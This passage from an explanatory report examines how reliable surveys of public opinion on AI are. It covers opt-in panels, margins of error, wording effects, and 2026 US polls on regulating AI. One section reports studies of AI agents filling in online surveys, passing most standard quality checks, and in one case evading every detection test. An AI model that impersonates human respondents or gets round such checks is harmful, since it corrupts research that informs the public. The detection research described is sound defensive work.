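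It is less clear how far these results apply to opinions. Pew's benchmarks are mostly facts about people, such as whether they received food stamps. The opt-in samples overestimated the share who did by 16 points. Mercer and Lau trace much of the opt-in error to respondents who say yes to almost anything, so the error in an opinion survey may depend on how its questions are phrased. If opinion estimates are also off by about 6 points, the error could easily reverse a result of 52% to 48%, but it would not overturn a majority as large as SIENNA's against robot partners.

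Other studies had similar results. MacInnis, Krosnick and colleagues (2018), in *The Accuracy of Measurements*, had already compared several sampling methods on 40 benchmark variables. Telephone and web surveys of probability samples were the most accurate, opt-in panels were the least accurate, and a blend of the two was in between. Rohr, Silber and Felderer (2025), in *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates*, found a similar pattern across eight German surveys for single figures, such as the share of people holding an opinion. The gap was smaller for relationships between variables, such as whether older people hold an opinion more often. Three of the opt-in surveys differed noticeably from one another even though they came from the same panel. Dutwin (2025), who runs a probability-based panel and so has an interest in the comparison, writes that opt-in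 estimates are often close to benchmarks for the whole country but less stable for particular groups.

Druckman and colleagues report that opt-in polls have generally forecast the US presidential vote at least as well as probability samples, and that the American National Election Studies missed the 2024 result by about 5.7 points. Trump supporters were less likely to accept an invitation to a probability survey, and weighting did not correct for this. If they decline because they distrust institutions, surveys about whether governments or companies should control AI could be biased for the same reason.

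Ivanovska and colleagues combined 44 studies of probability-based panels from 12 countries and found an average relative bias of 23%. This is a percentage of the benchmark, so it cannot be compared directly with Pew's 2.6 points. If the true figure is 10%, a relative bias of 23% means an estimate about 2.3 points too high or too low. Relative bias was about 19 points higher on very sensitive topics than on non-sensitive ones, even though most of these panels use no interviewer. The analysis did not cover opt-in panels, so it shows that probability-based panels have sizeable errors, but not that the two kinds of panel are equally accurate.

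### Two panels and a ban on sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to AI and animals, gave its survey on the moral status of AI to two samples in November and December 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) describe the results in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. The research company Ipsos and partner panels, including Dynata and Disqo, supplied one sample of 1,099 American adults, matched to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Prolific supplied the other sample, of 1,510 adults, through its "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for fewer characteristics.

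The samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items, even after weighting. Respondents from Prolific showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk from it.

| | Ipsos and partners | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believe that sentient robots or AIs already exist | 17% | 11% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
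| Have no experience with robots or AIs | 48% | 16% |
| Own an AI or robotic device | 29% | 43% |
| Have no religion, or are agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Have at least a bachelor's degree | 39% | 51% |
| Have an income of $100,000 or more (census: 39%) | 47% | 6% |

The nine-point gap on the ban is more than four times what chance would typically produce in samples of this size. In the institute's earlier surveys, which used Ipsos and its partners, support was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. It rose again in the 2024 Ipsos survey, but if the institute had switched to Prolific that year, it would have seen a fall of five points.

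Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of the gap between the Prolific and Ipsos results was due to differences in the make-up of the two samples, such as Prolific's members being more educated, more liberal and more used to AI. These differences explained only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern for AI. On how far AIs have minds, Prolific respondents scored 5 points lower on average, although they would be expected to score about 2 points higher given their background and experience. The panels' members seem to differ in some way that the survey did not measure, so adjusting the Prolific sample for the measured differences would not reproduce the Ipsos results.

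Comparing the Ipsos and Prolific samples does not show which is more accurate. Pauketat and colleagues call the Ipsos sample nationally representative and treat Prolific's results as the likely misestimate, but both samples consist of people who chose to join opt-in panels. Matching a sample to the census on six characteristics does not make it representative in others, and the Ipsos sample had too many people on high incomes. The two panels gave different results on the ban, and either or both could be wrong. Putting the same questions to a probability-based panel would give better, though still imperfect, evidence.

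### Privacy attitudes on MTurk and Prolific

Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison for privacy instead of sentience. They took 30 questions from a survey of 4,272 people on Pew's probability-based panel and put them to 800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and to two samples of 800 on Prolific. They compared the samples by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer. It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the samples have no answers in common. On a yes/no question, a distance of 0.07 means the percentages saying yes are 7 points apart.

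| Type of question | MTurk against Pew | Prolific (census-matched) against Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as using social media | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Experiences, such as having an account taken over | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Knowledge of privacy and security | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Perceptions, such as trust in companies' privacy policies | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Beliefs about what rights people should have | 0.15 | 0.07 |
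| All 30 questions | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Prolific respondents matched the public well on perceptions and on beliefs about rights, such as whether people should be able to have embarrassing photos removed from public search results. The questions about rights are the closest to a survey about norms. Prolific respondents matched the public poorly on knowledge because they knew more, while MTurk respondents were more often confident and wrong than the public. Removing careless answers and weighting the rest reduced MTurk's overall distance from the public to 0.17, which was still greater than Prolific's uncorrected distance.

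A study using data from 2013 to 2017 found MTurk responses on privacy fairly representative of Americans who were under 50 or had some college education. Tang and colleagues could not reproduce this finding in 2022. A panel's quality can change within a few years, so a good past result is limited evidence of its current quality.

These results offer only limited reassurance about Prolific. The average distance of 0.07 on beliefs is based on just four yes/no questions, with gaps ranging from 0 to 13 points, and the Sentience Institute's nine-point gap between panels would fit within that range. Pew also ran its survey in June 2019, while Tang and colleagues ran theirs in February 2022, so changes in public opinion may have widened some gaps and hidden others.

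### Margins of error

*AI Principles* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely US voters on the principles that should govern AI. In the poll, 77% agreed more with a statement that AI must stay under human control, and 11% with one that AI should run more independently. The pollsters ran the survey over two days using web panels. They weighted the results by gender, race, education, year of birth, 2024 vote and whether respondents passed attention checks, and reported a margin of error of 4.7%.

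If researchers repeated a random selection many times, 95% of the samples would give an estimate within the margin of error of the true figure, leaving other errors aside. For a simple random sample of 1,004 people, the margin is at most 3.1 points. The pollsters' higher figure probably allows for the extra variance that weighting causes, and it matches the margin for a random sample of about 435 people. But the pollsters do not name the panels or report any random selection. If panel members volunteered, nobody knows anyone's chance of being in the sample, and the calculation has no basis. The margin also leaves out the error that Meng's identity describes. In the earlier example of a survey of 2,000 people, the reported margin would have been 2.2 points, but the estimate would have been wrong by 3.6.

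In its 2010 report on online panels, the American Association for Public Opinion Research called it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample. As Langer notes, the association's current code allows measures of precision if pollsters describe the statistical model behind them and how they checked its assumptions. Many researchers report the figures anyway. Langer quotes the team behind CHIP50, a large opt-in survey of Americans, as calling confidence intervals for such samples "technically inappropriate" and saying they use them because it is common practice.

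The Fox News poll was more precise than the AI principles poll, with a reported margin of error of 3 points rather than 4.7. The more important difference is that the Fox News pollsters selected people at random. Even so, their margin is about what a simple random sample of 1,002 people would have, with little or no allowance for weighting and none for people who did not respond. Neither poll's margin matters much to its main results. In the Fox News poll, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and selection alone is unlikely to have produced a majority that large. But voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, which is too close to show which side is ahead, even using the reported margin.

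### What opt-in panels can still do well

Opt-in panels are more useful for experiments. A researcher might tell a randomly chosen half of the sample that a bank's AI system has made mistakes, then ask everyone whether humans should review loan refusals. Because the split is random, the two halves have the same kinds of people on average, and any bias in who joined the panel affects both. If the information raises support by 10 points among all kinds of people, the two halves will differ by about 10 points, even if overall support in the panel doesn't match that of the public.

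The size of the effect can still be wrong if some groups respond more strongly than others. Suppose the information raises support by 15 points among people who use AI every day and by 5 points among everyone else. The average effect would be 11 points in a panel with 60% daily users, but 8 points in a population with 30%. The panel overstates the effect but gets its direction right. Druckman and colleagues report that experiments on opt-in samples often agree with those on probability samples about the direction of an effect, while estimates of how many people hold an opinion agree much less often. These experiments can therefore show what changes people's minds about a rule, but not whether most people support it.

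Brick notes that US federal agencies also use opt-in panels to develop questionnaires and warning labels before a larger study. A team writing questions about AI liability could find out in an afternoon which ones people misread. Opt-in panels can also reach small groups, which Pew Research Center says is particularly costly by post. In eight days, Tang and colleagues got answers from 197 transgender and 79 Indigenous people on Prolific. Such samples can reveal concerns that a general survey would miss, although some people falsely claim to belong to a group to qualify for a paid survey.

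Jerit and Barabas (2023) argue that these samples will not reach their potential while the companies that supply them keep their methods private. Researchers can press suppliers for details of recruitment and include benchmark questions in the survey, such as whether respondents have a job or voted. If a panel's answers to these questions differ greatly from the population's, its figure for how many people want to ban sentient AI deserves less trust. A close match is weaker evidence that the figure is right, because the panel could still differ from the population in its views on AI.

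## False, careless and automated answers in web panels

Benchmarks can reveal that a web panel's genuine members differ from the rest of the population, but some answers don't express any member's opinion. People may click through without reading, pretend to be engineers to earn a fee, or ask a chatbot what to write. Software can also complete a whole survey on its own. Researchers often blame "bots" for all these problems, but each needs a different remedy.

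### Careless people, impostors, chatbots and AI agents

Inattentive respondents are real people who skim the questions or tick answers at random. Researchers try to catch them with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" on a particular line. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform. Sulik warns that someone who fails a check may just have had a momentary lapse.

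Other people lie to qualify for a survey. Langer imagines a panel member who claims to skydive, crochet and brew beer at home to get into a survey that pays 67 cents. People have the same reason to lie when a survey pays only those who work with AI. Leib Litman, co-founder of the panel company CloudResearch, studied MTurk accounts that had produced poor data and looked automated. When Litman's team showed the account users pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% used the Indian English name ("brinjal") instead of the American one. Video interviews then confirmed that apparent bots were people abroad, often with poor English, who wanted the money.

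Respondents who use chatbots may be who they claim to be and still not give their own answers. Some ask a chatbot to correct the grammar of an opinion they already hold, while others paste in whatever it writes. Xu and Malkin (2026) point out in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that researchers cannot distinguish these uses by reading the finished text. Chatbot help is mainly a problem for questions that need a written answer, because ticking a box is already easy.

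An AI agent can complete a survey without a person's involvement. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that such an agent could pass almost all standard quality checks. Researchers disagree about how many agents actually take part in surveys.

### Estimates from 1% to 41%

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 tests to several AI agents and to 211 people supervised in person. They kept five tests, including one based on typing patterns, that agents often failed but fewer than 2% of the people failed. They then surveyed between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven online platforms and flagged anyone who failed at least one of the five. The share flagged ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, compared with 2.4% of the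 people tested in person.

Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, surveyed 5,200 respondents and found far fewer AI agents. Their automated check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 samples and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In trials, the check had flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people.

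Prolific developed that check and paid for the study, and two of the study's authors work for the company. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, cites the results in an open letter that also promotes the company's identity and bot checks. The study used only participants with high approval ratings, which probably lowered its figures. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the check.

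Westwood and Frederick (2026) ran their own audit of Prolific, looking for suspicious typing speeds and pasted text. They flagged 4.4% of respondents and, as Langer reports, called AI contamination "a measurable present reality". Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood conflates people who get help from a chatbot with software that answers alone. They add that an agent can complete one survey much more easily than it can maintain a credible account on a panel that tracks its members over time. They also saw no sign that Westwood and Frederick had used the usual measures against chatbot help before counting cases. One of the letter's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

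Two other studies recorded what people typed and pasted, to check whether they had used chatbots. Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy, and *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) analysed 928 people's keystrokes.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
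| Gordon and colleagues | Failing an automated check for agents | 1% or less | 11% to 16% |
| Westwood and Frederick | Suspicious typing speed or pasting | 4.4% | not studied |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | Text that the person could not have typed | about 9% | not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | Signs of chatbot help with a written answer | under 10% | over 80% |

The studies' findings conflict less than their headline figures suggest. The estimates near 9% include people who pasted in a chatbot's text, whereas Gordon and colleagues mainly checked for software acting alone. Zhang and colleagues' 6% on Prolific is 12 people out of 200, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Every study that included MTurk found it much worse than Prolific. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026, so the MTurk figures mainly concern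 surveys researchers have already run.

Gordon and colleagues also found that, among human respondents, companies that use only their own panels supplied better data than marketplaces that combine many panels. This difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help. The finding favours Prolific's business model, but Litman's interviews also suggest that people cause most of the poor data.

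### Why failing a test does not prove that a respondent is a bot

If every agent and 2.4% of humans fail Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 6% failure rate on Prolific would mean that about 3.7% of respondents were agents ((6 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4)). Even that estimate may be too high, because people at home can fail a test by looking up answers or pasting text, while the people tested in person had a research assistant with them.

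The flagged responses in Gordon and colleagues' study were often inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the team had real AI agents take the survey, the agents outperformed humans on nearly all measures. The flagged responses therefore probably came from older, simpler scripts.

Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, suspected that several of their 39 Prolific participants were bots because their reaction times resembled simulated data. Another researcher showed that such reaction-time patterns could not establish that participants were bots, and the team accepted the criticism in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026).

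Passing the tests does not prove that a respondent is human either. One agent, whose designer knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests in advance, escaped detection every time. It cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) are not reassured by this, because the cost of running AI agents has fallen so quickly.

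### How false answers change a result

The damage depends on what the false answers are as well as on how many there are. Let c be the share of answers that are false, p the percentage of genuine respondents who say yes, and q the percentage of false answers that are yes. Then:

observed result = (1 − c)p + cq

If a share c of the answers is false, a share q of those false answers is yes, and a share p of genuine respondents say yes, the survey overstates p by c(q − p). Suppose 60% of genuine respondents want a human to review loan refusals, and 90% of the false answers are yes. If 6% of the answers are false, the survey result is 61.8% (0.94 × 60% + 0.06 × 90%). If 41% are false, it is 72.3%. As with selection bias, a larger sample from the same source would not reduce this error.

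If respondents clicked at random instead, so that half the false answers were yes, and 41% of all answers were false, the result would fall to 55.9%. False answers that split the same way as the genuine ones would not change it. An estimate of how many respondents are bots is therefore not enough to determine the size or direction of the error.

Researchers who don't know q can calculate the worst case by setting it to 0% and then to 100%. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 57% of Prolific respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI. If 6% of those answers were false, support among the genuine respondents was between 54% and 61%, still a majority. If 41% were false, it was between 27% and 97%. False answers cannot easily explain why support was nine points higher in the institute's other sample. If the Prolific sample had none, at least 21% of the other sample's answers would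 have to be false to produce the gap, even if every false answer favoured the ban.

Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions and behaviours more. If 6% of respondents click at random on a yes/no question, they lower an estimate that should be 60% by only 0.6 points, but raise one that should be 5% to 7.7%. A survey that asks whether people have fallen in love with a chatbot could overstate the number by half for this reason alone.

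### The church revival that YouGov withdrew

In 2024, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 13,000 people in England and Wales for the Bible Society, a Christian charity. The results seemed to show a religious revival. According to YouGov, 12% of people said they attended church at least once a month, up from 8% in 2018. Among people aged 18 to 24, the figure rose from 4% to 16% (Religion News Service, *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival*, 2026).

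Surveys based on random selection did not show a revival. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) reports results from the British Social Attitudes survey, which selects people at random from a list of postal addresses. The share of adults under 35 who attended a Christian service every week was 5% in 2018, 3% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. The survey moved from home interviews to online answers in 2020, which may have lowered reported attendance, but there was no clear rise among young people after the change.

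YouGov withdrew its finding in 2026. Its new analysis found enough fraudulent respondents in the groups that the survey had emphasised to change the main result by "a few points". The company had not properly applied some of its anti-fraud measures. If attendance had not changed since 2018 and every false respondent claimed to attend, false respondents making up as little as 4.3% of the sample could have produced the rise from 8% to 12%. The rise among young people would have required at least 12.5%. These figures are illustrative, since YouGov says it cannot determine the full effect.

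The survey's quotas made it more vulnerable to fraud. YouGov wanted enough young people from each ethnic group, but it has few genuine panel members in some of these groups. Fraudsters claim to belong to them because they expect to receive more surveys and more rewards. A survey of AI ethics that sets quotas for small groups, perhaps to find out how AI affects minorities, could attract fraud in the same way. The Bible Society had asked YouGov about the survey's methods but could not inspect the company's fraud detection systems. Organisations that buy AI surveys from panel companies usually cannot inspect such systems either.

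### Why surveys about AI are especially exposed

In a survey about AI, using a chatbot to answer is directly connected with the opinion that researchers want to measure, while in most other surveys there is no obvious connection. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed.

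MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. The contamination formula implies that the flagged MTurk responses averaged about 3.9.

Zhang and colleagues presume that AI wrote the flagged responses. But people who use chatbots to fill in surveys probably think doing so is acceptable, and removing them would remove a genuine opinion. Suppose 30% of the public sometimes fill in surveys with a chatbot, and 80% of them favour light regulation of AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. True support is 59%, but excluding all of them would give an estimate of 50%. Keeping them is also a problem if the chatbot chose their answers.

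In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), respondents who said they would probably join a panel combining people with AI had more favourable attitudes to AI than those who said they probably would not, averaging 3.63 on the attitude scale compared with 3.13. They were asked about an openly mixed panel and only stated an intention, so the result may not apply to people who use chatbots secretly.

Chatbots can also make opinion look more uniform than it is. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that chatbots' answers vary less than people's and reflect the dominant patterns in their training data. If many respondents ask the same chatbot why companies should or should not pay for harm caused by AI, researchers may mistake one model's repeated reasoning for a public consensus.

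### What identity checks and random recruitment can repair

Surveys with an open link have the least protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey about foot care that its organisers promoted through social media and professional groups in 2025. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the organisers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. Surveys that recruit AI practitioners through social media, such as Loakman and Lin's, face the same risk.

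Panel companies can check identity documents, look for duplicate accounts and follow members' behaviour over time, which makes it harder for one person to open many accounts or claim to live in another country. But someone who has shown a passport can still ask a chatbot for answers or answer without reading the questions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) notes that nobody has independently tested the platforms' current defences against determined attackers.

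Stricter identity checks can introduce a new sampling bias. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect biometric identification to be refused most often by people with reason to avoid a registry, such as undocumented workers and political minorities. Some of these people may also have the most to fear from AI surveillance. A panel could then contain fewer false answers and still give a worse estimate of how many people oppose facial recognition.

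Random recruitment prevents people from volunteering for money under several names, because the panel operator chooses whom to invite. Langer cites research by Pape and Price (2026) that found disengaged respondents far less common in probability-based panels than in opt-in ones. But members still answer at home, as in any other web panel, and random selection cannot stop them from using a chatbot.

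An interviewer or research assistant in the room can confirm that a person is answering and see whether they consult a phone, but this does not make the sample representative. Westwood suggests that researchers may have to go back to student samples and address-based sampling. Students are easy to supervise in a laboratory, but their views on AI may differ greatly from those of the public. Visiting randomly chosen addresses lets interviewers supervise a more representative sample, but it costs much more and is subject to the non-response that already affects face-to-face surveys.

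## What opinion questions find and how wording changes the answer

Even with a random sample of real people who read every question carefully, a survey's result depends on the questions. In 2026 several American pollsters asked about AI and its regulation, each in different words. In every poll, a majority was worried about AI or favoured more control over it, but it is less clear which rules people would accept.

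### Five American polls from 2026

Universities ran three of the polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the University of Pennsylvania's results, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports Quinnipiac University's, and The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports a survey by Johns Hopkins University. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a poll by AP-NORC, a joint centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. The table shortens the questions but keeps the pollsters' main terms.

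| Poll | Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 1,330 adults, probability-based web panel, February to March | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 1,202 adults, random telephone numbers, September | 86% support, 9% oppose |
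| Labow (AP-NORC) | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 2,140 adults, probability-based panel, September | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Navigator Research | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | National survey, October | 66% more, 12% less |
| The Independent (Johns Hopkins) | Should people have a legal right to deal with a human in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices? | 2,122 adults, reported in June | Over 73% yes |

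Together these polls are good evidence that most American adults want more control over AI than they have now. All five majorities would still be majorities if the polls were off by six points, about the average error Pew found for opt-in panels. At least three of the polls also began with random selection. Annenberg and AP-NORC use probability-based panels, and Quinnipiac's interviewers called random numbers for its May survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Majorities within each party are less secure. In the Annenberg poll, 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

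The polls don't all measure the same opinion, so it means little that three of the results lie between 64% and 66%. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still want companies, not the government, to slow it down. The size of a majority also doesn't show how much people care. In Navigator's poll, 21% put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

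Similar questions can produce majorities of different sizes. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* lists a Quinnipiac poll from April 2025 in which 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. When Pew asked in August 2024 whether people worried more about the government going too far or not far enough, 58% chose not far enough. Some of the 11-point difference may reflect the eight months between the polls, but the wording may also matter, because a person can find today's rules inadequate and still fear that new ones will go too far.

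The Johns Hopkins result does not mean that people want to keep AI out of medicine or the courts. In March, an earlier edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 81% wanted AI and a human to work together on medical scans, while 14% wanted a human alone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. A rule requiring human supervision fits these answers better than a ban on AI.

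### Why broad agreement can carry little information

According to Gallup, 97% of Americans want rules for AI safety, but they disagree about who should write them. A principle that almost everyone accepts gives little help in choosing between policies they disagree about. Suppose half of all adults would accept a two-year delay to new medical AI so that regulators could test it. If 99% of that half and 95% of the other half agree that "AI should be safe", overall agreement is 97%. Knowing that someone agrees with the principle then raises the chance that they would accept the delay from 50% to only 51%.

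Some people also agree with almost any statement, out of politeness, haste or a belief that whoever wrote it had good reasons. This tendency, called agreement bias or acquiescence, can affect answers to yes/no questions that mention only one side. For example, the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. Its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 76% said yes and 12% said no.

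A pollster could measure the bias by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Imagine that 70% agree that companies must prove safety before release, while 40% of the other half agree that companies may release systems without proving it. The two figures add up to 110%, although nobody can consistently accept both statements. Let a be the share of people who agree with anything, and p the share of everyone else who want proof of safety. Then:

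a + (1 − a)p = 70%

a + (1 − a)(1 − p) = 40%

Adding the equations gives 1 + a = 110%, so a is 10% and p is 67%. The bias has raised measured support by only three points, but the same bias would turn real support of 47% into an apparent majority of 52%. Annenberg and AP-NORC largely avoid the problem by asking people to choose between "too much" and "too little", or "too fast" and "too slow".

Many questions also leave out the drawbacks of a rule. Quinnipiac told respondents that safety standards might slow AI development, which seems like a drawback, but about three-quarters of them may have seen it as another reason to say yes. In the same poll, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% thought they should slow down.

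Losing ground to China would have been a more painful trade-off. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but notes that it is unclear how they would rank these two aims. The AP-NORC poll did not force a choice either, because it asked how important each aim was. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that most adults in that poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers, limit environmental harm and grow the economy.

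The AI governance nonprofit Fathom tried to make the trade-offs explicit in an online survey of 2,036 people. Respondents rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, considered them again with drawbacks attached, such as liability for companies or higher spending for taxpayers, and then chose between competing positions. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when cooperation required the United States to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. Fathom's researchers say support for child safety and corporate accountability held up with the trade-offs stated.

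The lower figure is not necessarily the public's true opinion. The words "ceding control" describe what the United States would give up, but not what other countries would give up in return. Support might have risen instead if the question had included inspections of Chinese AI laboratories. In May, Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Voters split almost evenly overall, but six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred independence. Estimating how much control people would give up for a given gain in safety requires a choice experiment.

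Words such as "fair" can hide disagreement too. Two people may both want a bank's AI system to treat applicants fairly, but one may mean that everyone should face the same income threshold, and the other that men and women should be approved equally often. If women in the area earn less on average, the bank usually cannot satisfy both. A survey could find 95% support for fairness without giving the bank any reason to prefer one rule over the other.

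### Opinions made up on the spot

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic argument for this in the 1960s, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave matters such as electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, and their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did.

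If people changed their minds gradually, the correlation between their answers should fall as the interviews get further apart. A correlation of 0.4 after two years should drop to about 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) after four. If instead 40% of people had fixed opinions, evenly split, and the other 60% tossed a coin at each interview, the correlation would stay at 0.4. Converse concluded that on this question a minority had firm opinions and most of the rest answered more or less at random.

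Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that vague questions can produce the same pattern. If everyone has a stable opinion but each answer reflects it with some random error, the correlation between their answers will also be the same after two years as after four. A related reply is that people can hold general values without having views on details. Someone who distrusts large companies may never have thought about licences for AI models, but will probably favour them when a pollster asks. That answer reflects a real value, but a question that stressed government bureaucracy might bring a different one to mind.

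Polls on AI fit this reply fairly well. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little, while 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The questionnaire may explain part of that difference. Several Annenberg questions got almost no "not sure" answers and others got many, which suggests that only some offered the option. But Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found a similar result in June 2026. 80% favoured letting the federal government block the release of a risky AI system, but when asked who should generally have the final say in a safety dispute between the government and AI companies, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure.

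For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults on the research organisation RAND's American Life Panel in spring 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of having "a responsible entity" monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it 10. The question mentioned no cost, and few people would object to oversight by someone responsible.

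The same people then said whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose another option, more than half preferred a public-private or multinational partnership, although 72% of the full sample had given US leadership in AI a 6 or higher. This does not necessarily contradict Fathom's result, because the word "partnership" does not mention any loss of American control.

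Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have distrusted every option. In Navigator's poll, 17% trusted none of the listed bodies to regulate AI. Another 48% included independent experts among the three they trusted most, an option missing from the RAND list. The RAND question is also weak evidence about regulation because it concerns running AI systems, and a person might want companies to run them and the government to inspect them.

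Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, which gives some idea of how firm their opinions were. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's future impact on the United States, 0.55 for building data centres nearby, and 0.66 for how often they used AI. Opinions about AI's impact were nearly as stable as people's reports of how often they used AI, so most respondents were probably not answering at random. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, and random answers would not produce such a large shift in one direction. Annenberg does not give a correlation for its question on regulation.

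### What people mean by "AI"

Two people who answer the same question about AI may have different technologies in mind. Second Raven examined this in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* after two 2025 polls seemed to conflict. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found five times as many people concerned about AI as excited.

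The firm put the Ipsos question to 500 US adults in October 2025, and 50% agreed that the benefits were greater while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, but others pictured search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Among people who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered effects on society, such as job losses, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

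Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about. The interviews do not establish this, because they took place after people had answered. Someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify a negative answer. To test the explanation, researchers could ask a random half of the sample about AI's effects on their own lives and the other half about its effects on society.

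How pollsters describe AI may also affect the answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. In April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description, and 48% expected more good than harm. The description may have made people think of hostile machines. But Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options, so people who leaned only slightly towards good did not have to choose between a strong answer and a neutral one.

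What respondents mean by "AI" matters for a legal rule even if overall support is high. People who want the government to license "AI" because they are thinking of chatbots may not have endorsed licences for the software banks use to assess loans.

### The 2023 polls on pausing AI research

In March 2023, an open letter signed by many technology leaders asked AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. YouGov used three wordings to ask Americans about a pause and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% opposed. Rethink Priorities also asked about a pause in April, surveying 2,444 adults from Prolific and adjusting the results to match the US population. It found 51% in favour, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

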